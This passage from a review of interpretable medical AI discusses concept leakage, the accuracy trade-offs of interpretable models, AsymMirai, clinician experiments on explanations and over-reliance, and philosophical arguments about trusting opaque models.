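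Some medical models list findings but have no bottleneck. They predict the findings and the diagnosis side by side, and the diagnosis need not depend on the list. Correcting a finding may therefore leave the diagnosis unchanged.

### Findings that carry hidden information

Many concept bottleneck models are "soft", meaning they pass on a number such as 0.93 for each finding, while "hard" ones pass on only "present" or "absent". The number can also carry information about something other than the finding, which is called concept leakage. During training, the network may learn to output 0.93 for a nodule that also has some unnamed pattern suggesting cancer, and 0.88 for one that doesn't. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the value for "young" also carried the name of a basketball team, which helped the model classify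 the person in the picture as male.

Leakage makes the explanation misleading, because a doctor thinks the number for "spiky edge" describes only the edge when part of it stands for something else. It also makes corrections unpredictable. If she changes 0.93 to 1 because the edge is clearly spiky, she deletes the hidden information as well.

One measure of leakage compares the network's value for a finding with the true label:

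leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y))

Here y is the diagnosis, c is the true label for the finding, and ĉ is the network's value for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and I is how much knowing c or ĉ reduces it. Suppose half of the nodules are cancers, and 80% of the cancers and 20% of the harmless nodules really have spiky edges. Knowing the true label then removes 28% of the uncertainty. If the network reports a spiky edge for 90% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless nodules, its value removes 53%. The leakage is the difference, 0.25, because the network's value gives more information about the diagnosis than the true label does.

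The score is reliable only if the labels are correct. If radiologists missed some spiky edges and the network found them, its values would predict cancer better than the labels, and this would look like leakage. The score also covers only one finding at a time, so it can miss information spread across several. To address this, the basketball paper trains one classifier on the true labels of a group of findings and another on the network's values, then compares how well they do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concepts instead. If the model depends on their meaning, its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

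*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept bottleneck models with an ordinary network on three sets of photographs. The table shows how often the models and the network identified the subject correctly.

| Photographs | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects labelled by part (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
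| Objects labelled by part (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of leakage. PartImageNet has only 40 named parts for 158 classes, and a model given the true list of parts identifies about 12% of the images correctly. The soft bottlenecks scored about six times as high, so most of their accuracy must have come from information the named parts don't contain. Yet they identified the parts with at least 98% accuracy, so checking the findings would not have revealed the leakage.

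Hard bottlenecks showed almost no leakage, but they can still misreport which features are present. The researchers also tested the bird models on artificial images in which one feature had been swapped for another, and all of them did worse than guessing at detecting the new feature. They may have recognised the species first and then listed the features it usually has. A medical model that did this would recognise pneumonia in some other way and report the findings that normally go with it, even in a patient who lacked one of them.

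### What the restriction costs in accuracy

For images, how much accuracy a model loses depends largely on whether its list of terms is complete enough. Hard bottlenecks lost almost no accuracy with the detailed descriptions available for birds, but lost most of it with a short list of parts. None of these photographs were medical, but a radiologist's list of findings could be incomplete in the same way.

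For tables, the cost is usually small. Caruana and colleagues compared their models with two opaque methods that combine large numbers of decision trees (the scores are AUROCs):

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

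*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more variables, but their advantage shrank over time. Results on medical data did not differ significantly from those on other data. Many of the networks were tiny, and the review counted any network with at least 150 weights beyond its first layer as large. Its search ended in November 2024.

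Newer opaque models are much stronger. The leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 41 methods on 142 datasets. The best, a network trained in advance on many other tables, won 83% of its comparisons with other methods, while the best linear model won 25%. The leaderboard doesn't include a GAM, so it shows how much performance is lost by limiting a model to straight lines, but not by limiting it to readable curves. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new GAM with combined terms on another benchmark, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. The paper also reports that additive models have an advantage when new data differ from the training data, which often happens when a model is used at another hospital.

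A GAM can still lose a lot of accuracy when an outcome depends on many variables acting together, because it normally includes only the effects of single variables and pairs of variables.

### AsymMirai, a simpler version of Mirai

Mirai is a neural network that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, wanted to know what Mirai relies on (*AsymMirai*, 2024). They gave it mammograms in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai rated the risk as low every time, even when the image showed a lesion that needed attention, so it evidently depends on differences between the two breasts.

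The team then built AsymMirai, which bases its risk score almost entirely on differences between the left and right breasts. It keeps Mirai's first layers, which convert each image into a grid of features, and replaces the rest with a subtraction. For each of the two standard views, it compares the breasts location by location and finds the small area where they differ most. The risk score is the average of the largest differences from the two views. A doctor can see these areas marked on the mammogram. Unlike a heat map added afterwards, these marks show the areas used to calculate the score.

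| Years ahead | AsymMirai (AUROC) | Mirai (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two models' performance in all three rows. They describe the performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but both models rated the same women, so the difference between them matters more than the overlap. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores, and nobody has explained the rest.

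The marked areas help doctors recognise some mistakes. In one woman, AsymMirai had responded to a breast implant visible on only one side of the image, and in another to poor positioning. The team also found an AUROC of 0.92 for three-year risk among 183 women whose marked area stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This result needs confirmation, because the group was small and the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after seeing how it affected accuracy.

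AsymMirai is only partly interpretable. The features it subtracts come from Mirai's layers and have no names, so a doctor learns where the breasts differ but not how. Like Mirai, it also performs worse in African American women (three-year AUROC of 0.63) than in white women (0.73).

Rudin has suggested banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Mirai would still be allowed because it is more accurate. Under her milder proposal, its developers would have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, so that hospitals could decide whether Mirai's extra 0.05 is worth having. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* still used the original Mirai to select women for faster follow-up.

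### Signals that have no name

A strict bottleneck must give two patients the same result if they have the same values for every named finding, however much their scans differ in other ways. It therefore can't use an unnamed signal. If EchoNext detects valve disease from an unnamed pattern in the ECG, a model limited to the features that cardiologists already measure will miss the disease in any patient whose only sign is that pattern.

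Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. This is plausible when the pattern involves known variables. For example, the pneumonia model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues had not expected and tentatively linked to retirement. But a GAM can only discover relationships among variables already in the table, such as age and death, so it can't discover a property of an image that nobody has measured.

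A hybrid model can use such a signal by adding an unexplained remainder to the named findings:

log-odds = (score from named findings) + r(image)

In the lung example, a smooth nodule had a score of −2 and a risk of 12%. If the remainder adds 1.8, the total is −0.2 and the risk is 45%. The radiologist can see that the named findings don't account for most of the risk, and may decide to order another scan. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes hybrid models that add unnamed neurons to the named findings, and criticizes them because part of the prediction no longer depends on concepts people understand.

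The remainder can also interfere with corrections. Unless training prevents it, r may respond to spiky edges too. If it does, then when the radiologist changes "spiky edge" to absent, the named score falls by 2.5 points, but r still includes its response to the edges.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes training a bottleneck model to imitate an opaque model, without adding unnamed neurons. This can improve how the bottleneck model combines the named findings, but it still can't use anything outside them unless the bottleneck leaks. *AnyBottle* (2026) warns that such a model may also copy the opaque model's shortcuts.

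Alternatively, researchers can identify part of the remainder and add it to the list of findings, as they did when they built a simple Alzheimer's classifier from the lengths of DNA fragments. Whether doctors should use the rest before anyone can explain it depends partly on how much accuracy it adds.

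## Do explanations help doctors judge AI advice?

Experiments so far suggest that explanations help doctors judge AI advice only a little. Explanations often make people follow an AI more, but few studies show that they help anyone notice when it is wrong. The best results come from specialists who received explanations in familiar medical terms, and even those gains are small or could have other causes.

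### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation helps a doctor judge advice if it makes her more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. Her average accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose she diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 750 right on her own, while the AI gets 800 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right about 600 patients. Only the AI is right about another 200, and only the doctor is right about 150, so the result depends on how she responds to its advice on these 350. The table gives three hypothetical responses.

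| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 200) | 100 | 160 | 120 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 150) | 45 | 90 | 15 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 1,000) | 805 | 820 | 855 |

The persuasive explanation raises her accuracy, but it also doubles her over-reliance (following AI advice when it is wrong), so she gives up 90 correct diagnoses instead of 45. If the AI diagnosed only 700 patients correctly, perhaps because a new hospital used different scanners, the same explanation would lower her correct diagnoses from 770 to 755.

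Reported trust is an even poorer measure, because a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis is worse off than one who doubts it.

### Biased models with heat maps

Researchers can test over-reliance directly by deliberately giving people bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

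The participants assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell from the 73.0% measured without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
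|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' heat maps were meant to look wrong, highlighting areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones, whose density reveals a patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. But the heat maps reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped moderately, but even at the top of that range, the loss would still have been about 4 points. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

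A misplaced bright spot on a heat map is a useful warning only to a reader who knows how to interpret it. Jabbour makes a similar point in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The study's participants were not radiologists, and many may never have used a heat map. They were also answering a web survey, so a wrong diagnosis would not have harmed anyone.

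### Lay people, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation, including text from a language model. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Each participant received the AI's answers in one of four forms, and the table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

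| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Forms of advice that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Text gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the bare answer would be better than text for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

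The text came from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. It wrote reasons for answers that a different network had already given, whether those answers were right or wrong. In one case the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Xu and colleagues found that such texts rarely invented signs of disease and more often cited ambiguous ones. A reader who checked the text against the photograph could therefore easily have agreed with it. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay participants found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

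The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the answer alone and 17.7 points with the text, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors.

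That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Without AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few correct diagnoses to abandon. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is relying too much on the AI, but her accuracy stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who were right only when the AI was right. But whether someone gets this label depends partly on skill. Most participants saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two such cases 78% of the time and all three 69% of the time, so she would probably count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice,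 because better diagnosticians are more likely to get at least one case right when the AI is wrong.

One clear benefit of the text was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This benefit remained when the AI was wrong. It is useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test. For lay people, the text made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

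The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and text before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, although final accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis only, five ranked diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more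 accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

But asking GPT-4 for reasoning also improved its answers, which complicates the comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4's diagnosis was right and how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis. The ranges cover both cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones.

| Form of advice | AI right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
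|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. It did so compared with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about equally rarely. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, 94% still agreed with it, so the flaws in the reasoning did not put them off. (Some would have reached the same diagnosis alone, and these figures count them as following the advice.)

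The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of better answers. One analysis adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, and it still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another kept only the cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, and found no significant effect. But this second analysis left out many of the cases where advice could make a difference, so the question remains open. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

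Dermatologists have also gained from an AI that names a recognised feature of melanoma and marks its location in the image. In the first study of this system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations made 116 clinicians more trusting and more confident but no more accurate. In the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images and were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

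Other specialists have gained less from explanations. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations to predictions brought no significant further gain for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. Some did worse with explanations than with predictions alone.

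### What doctors like and accept

Many studies measure whether doctors like or accept an explanation, which doesn't show whether it improves their judgement. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested how 63 surgeons and physicians responded to an AI's result alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. The doctors accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation, and rated that version easiest to use, at 73 out of 100 compared with 60 for the result alone. Greater acceptance is useful when the advice is sound, but it is a disadvantage when the advice is wrong.

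Doctors may also like an explanation because it agrees with them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of AI for heart patients, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart that gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance," the clinician said. Judging models this way could lead doctors to trust a poor model that relies on the same marker and reject one that has found a real but unfamiliar signal.

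Some of the trust can come from presentation alone. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students preferred one type of explanation to SHAP, largely because it came as text instead of a chart. Lack and colleagues cite evidence that people can trust an AI more when it gives an explanation, even if the content is random. They want to discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. The results for lay people in the melanoma experiment support this view, but a complete ban would also remove the text that helped physicians recognise when they were unsure.

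In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 people, mostly doctors and a few medical students, about eight kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. Of these participants, 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. Their favourite explanation was a box around the suspicious area with a written report. They also assessed one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each kind of explanation. Across all eight kinds, 50% trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Even the favourite led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses.

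Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants found them harder to understand than no explanation. This ranking is uncertain, though, because there was only one incorrect example of each kind, and some X-rays may have been harder than others. The overall rate of 50% is more informative, but we can't tell how much harm the AI did without knowing how many people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

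Doctors can explore some AI systems instead of being given a fixed picture or paragraph. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested one such system, AICare, with 16 clinicians who treat kidney disease or pregnant women. It shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, lets the doctor open the measurements behind each risk factor, and adds a recommendation from a language model. The clinicians found their work less demanding and felt more confident, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than at baseline. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Extra confidence without better accuracy is a doubtful benefit, because it could lead a doctor to skip a test that would have revealed a mistake.

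### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in readers' experience. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, whereas a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. Clinicians using AICare fit this pattern. Senior clinicians opened more of the underlying data and challenged the system's reasoning, while junior ones used it to organise their analysis.

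But general medical experience may not be enough. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had medical training, and the biased models still misled them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, more experienced dermatologists gained no more from the explanations than less experienced ones. Doctors probably need to know about the specific thing an explanation shows, such as how a melanoma's border looks or what a misplaced heat map means.

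An explanation also has to give the reader something to check, and it must be more likely to fail the check when the AI is wrong. In one illustration in Wagner and Schlippe's paper, the diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the accompanying report describes a small pneumothorax, which is air outside the lung, and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor can see that the report doesn't support the diagnosis. The text about the irregular mole contained no such sign of error, because its description was plausible and only the conclusion was wrong. If a network relies on a pattern that doctors can't see, they can't check it, and a fluent text about familiar features would direct their attention to something else.

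Checking an AI's reasons takes time, and most experiments allow more of it than a hospital does. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and the diagnosis-only version 63. At 250 words a minute, the difference is about half a minute per patient, or half an hour a day for a radiologist who reads 60 scans. The senior clinicians who questioned AICare also took slightly longer than the others. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, cite earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to adopt an AI's answer by default when they are short of time. A busy doctor might therefore read the conclusion and skip the reasons, but the experiments described here did not vary the time available to test this.

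### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, that spares doctors from having to judge the AI's advice. A doctor and an AI assess the patient separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them.

In the earlier example, the first doctor and the AI are both right about 600 patients and disagree about 350. If the second doctor is also right 75% of the time, she picks the correct answer for about 262 of the 350, which brings the total to about 862 correct diagnoses. This approach uses no explanation, and its result is slightly better than the result with the informative explanation.

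Berger and colleagues tested the method on real decisions by combining answers that people had already given in earlier experiments. The ten datasets, four of them medical, contained more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Against people whose AI advice came with explanations, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three.

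Only one of those 16 comparisons was medical. It used the data from the first dermatology study described above, in which explanations had not helped, and the tree improved accuracy by about 3 points. The other comparisons involved reviews of beer, books and hotels, so the count of 11 out of 16 is weak evidence by itself about medicine.

When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad but mostly kept their first answer, so ignoring good advice was a bigger problem in these datasets than over-reliance. The second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, which helps explain the improvement. Explanations did not consistently make people better at telling good advice from bad.

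When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. The AI and the two people evidently found some of the same cases difficult. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that cared most about preventing the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer ordinary advice.

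Having the doctor and the AI judge independently also requires a second person to settle disagreements in 22% to 49% of cases. Senior doctors could do this, seeing only the disputed patients. But part of the benefit may come from the extra opinion rather than from keeping the judgements independent. A fairer comparison would also offer a second opinion to doctors who receive AI advice. Berger and colleagues worked from recorded answers, so they could not see how doctors would behave knowing that a colleague would settle any disagreement.

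A vote is a poor solution when doctors cannot see the signal. The three comparisons that the tree lost all involved fake hotel reviews, which people identified correctly only 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. At those rates, the tree would be right only about 70% of the time if the mistakes were unrelated. A cardiologist looking for valve disease on an ECG that shows no visible signs of it is in much the same position. If EchoNext correctly flags the patient but the cardiologist sees nothing, a second cardiologist will probably see nothing either, and the two will overrule the warning. An echocardiogram would settle the disagreement better than another opinion on the same ECG.

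## Is it reasonable to rely on a result that nobody can explain?

It can be reasonable, especially when someone can check the result without knowing how the AI reached it. A computer can check a mathematical proof this way, and an echocardiogram can confirm a diagnosis of valve disease. But no test can confirm that the treatment an AI recommended for one patient was the best one for her. Doctors then have to rely on evidence about the system as a whole, and philosophers disagree about how much that evidence can justify.

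### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for accepting unexplained results in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given patients lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although how it works is still uncertain. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces on it very well. London argues that doctors seldom understand the causes of disease that thoroughly, so careful testing is often a better reason to use something than a theory of why it works.

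Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have a treatable cancer. An opaque model finds 85 of them, and a simpler one that doctors can read finds 80. A hospital that chooses the simpler model misses five more cancers. London calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the loss.

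In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a correct warning helps only if a doctor acts on it. If doctors act on 70% of the opaque model's correct warnings and 90% of the readable model's, the opaque model leads to treatment for about 60 people and the readable one for 72. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque. They also describe interviews with pathologists, some of whom cared less about accuracy because they wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves.

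The reply depends on how often doctors act on the opaque model's correct warnings. In this example, that model does more good than the readable one if doctors act on at least 85% of those warnings, and a hospital might achieve that by showing them the model's track record. The experiments with doctors also suggest that explanations can make people follow wrong advice as well as correct advice. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate, readable model will sometimes be better for patients. To find out when, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes under each model.

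### What a drug trial shows

The comparison with lithium is a good argument against banning every model that nobody can explain, and Hatherley and colleagues accept it for that purpose. Whether it also justifies relying on a particular model depends on how closely the evidence for that model resembles the evidence for a drug.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the drug. The two groups therefore tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the drug works.

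Most tests of medical AI instead compare a model's output with diagnoses in existing records. This measures accuracy, but a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always help the patient. For example, a model might find more tumours that grow too slowly to harm anyone. A model with only this kind of evidence is more like a drug with promising laboratory results than like lithium.

An AI system can also change with every software update, whereas a lithium tablet made this year has the same active ingredient as one made in 1980. Some systems keep learning from new data, and *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that their performance can change unpredictably. Suppose an update raises the number of correct diagnoses from 900 to 920 in 1,000. It may have corrected 50 mistakes and introduced 30 new ones. If most of the new mistakes affect young women, the model has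 become worse for them even though its overall score has improved.

New patients are a problem for drugs too, because, as London points out, people in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, for example by having other illnesses. But a model's output can also depend on the hospital's X-ray machine and how staff use it, as it did with the COVID-19 networks, while the way aspirin works does not.

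London's proposal allows for much of this. Regulators would restrict each AI system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. London applies this to the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. The model is right about which patients are most likely to die under the usual care, which for asthma means intensive care, but its scores are dangerously wrong as a guide to who can safely stay at home. On this view, the hospital mainly needed to know which question it could use its data to answer. That is true, but the researchers noticed the problem only because one of their programs produced a rule they could read.

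### Consent to advice without reasons

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares two positions. On the Validation View, a doctor may use an AI's output if the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs an explanation of that particular output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together, using an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque AI ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. The doctor knows the likely side effects but can't say why this operation should work better than the alternatives, and telling the patient that the system is usually right hardly seems enough.

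Patients can give real consent to taking lithium, even though nobody fully understands how it works. They need to know what is likely to happen with and without the drug, what the alternatives are, and how certain the doctor is. *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities* therefore goes too far in claiming that informed consent becomes a formality when patients can't understand the logic of an AI's treatment plan.

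The ranking in Holm's example leaves out much of this. Suppose the AI estimates a 4% chance that the cancer will return within ten years if surgeons remove both breasts, and a 7% chance after a smaller operation with radiotherapy. A ranking by this risk alone puts the larger operation first, but a woman might reasonably accept the extra 3 percentage points of risk to keep her breasts. She can make that choice if she knows the two percentages, even if nobody can explain how the AI calculated them. Holm makes a related point about a patient called Hannah, who might refuse a treatment because of her religion or because it would end an activity she loves. Hannah has to judge for herself how much these things matter, because no prediction can settle that.

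If the patient asks whether the 4% takes her mother's cancer into account, the doctor can check the list of inputs. If she asks whether the AI works for women of her age, the doctor needs test results for that age group. But if she asks why her risk is higher than her sister's, the doctor can answer only with an explanation of the model. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model would be worse than none, because she would be consenting based on false information.

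Holm recognises that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but compares them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave and still helps people understand them. However, the gas law also predicts what happens when someone heats or compresses a gas, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can't reliably predict the effect of changing an input. Holm concedes that explanation methods have yet to reach the standard of tested scientific models, but thinks they may.

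### Responsibility and trust

If an AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis, it is often unclear who is responsible. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* calls the division of professional and legal responsibility "incompletely resolved". Holm argues that doctors need to understand the evidence they use because they are responsible for judging it.

It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for the things she can judge. If she uses a model on a child when its developers tested it only on adults, or skips a simple test that would have confirmed the result, the mistake is at least partly hers. But she can't be expected to find a flaw hidden in millions of weights. The developer and the hospital are better placed to find it because they can compare results from many patients.

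Opacity also makes it harder to learn from a mistake. If a model is known to miss one cancer in ten, a single missed cancer could be an expected failure or the first sign of a new fault. When a radiologist misses a tumour, her colleagues can ask what she looked at and why she dismissed it, although she may not remember her reasons correctly. With an opaque model, they have to collect similar cases and look for a pattern.

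Defenders of opaque AI often point out that human reasoning is opaque too. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* examines a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions such as courts and review boards compensate for this by making people give reasons that others can challenge. Maclure therefore wants the law to require organisations to be able to explain any algorithmic decision that affects a person's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

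*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that institutions can also review AI without knowing how it works. Ethics boards, regulators and the agencies that decide what public health systems pay for can demand evidence that a tool is safe and effective. That evidence gives patients a good reason to accept a hospital's use of the tool. It is less satisfactory for a patient who wants to know why someone else received a kidney before her, because a tool can be accurate on average and still have treated her unfairly. The paper holds that even rationing decisions don't require a strong form of explainability, whereas Babic and colleagues made an exception for them.

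Many discussions of these problems use the word "trust", which has two meanings. People who say they trust their brakes mean only that the brakes usually work. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* describes a fuller kind of trust, which is relying on others to act competently and in good faith. Holm argues that an AI can be reliable but can't earn this fuller trust because it can't have the right motives. Hatherley makes a similar argument and adds that trust creates moral obligations for the person who is trusted. Mainz disputes Hatherley's argument in *Medical AI*. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a proposal to speak of "confidence" in AI instead, meaning the expectation that what has happened before will happen again.

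The distinction matters in practice because a patient can trust her doctor to choose tools in her interest, while the doctor can judge a tool only by evidence of its performance. A chatbot's friendly tone adds nothing to that evidence. The experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* defined trusting an AI as giving it discretion over a specific health care task, and agreed that people should promote such trust only where it is well grounded.

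### Can a process be reliable if nobody can follow it?

Scientists had a similar problem with computer simulations before neural networks became common. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that matters for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know all of this. Durán and Formanek explain that a person may be unable to see every step of a calculation, or may see them all but have no time to check them. Checking a billion multiplications at one a second would take almost 32 years, and many networks do more than a billion for a single image. A weather simulation can be opaque in this sense even to meteorologists who know its equations.

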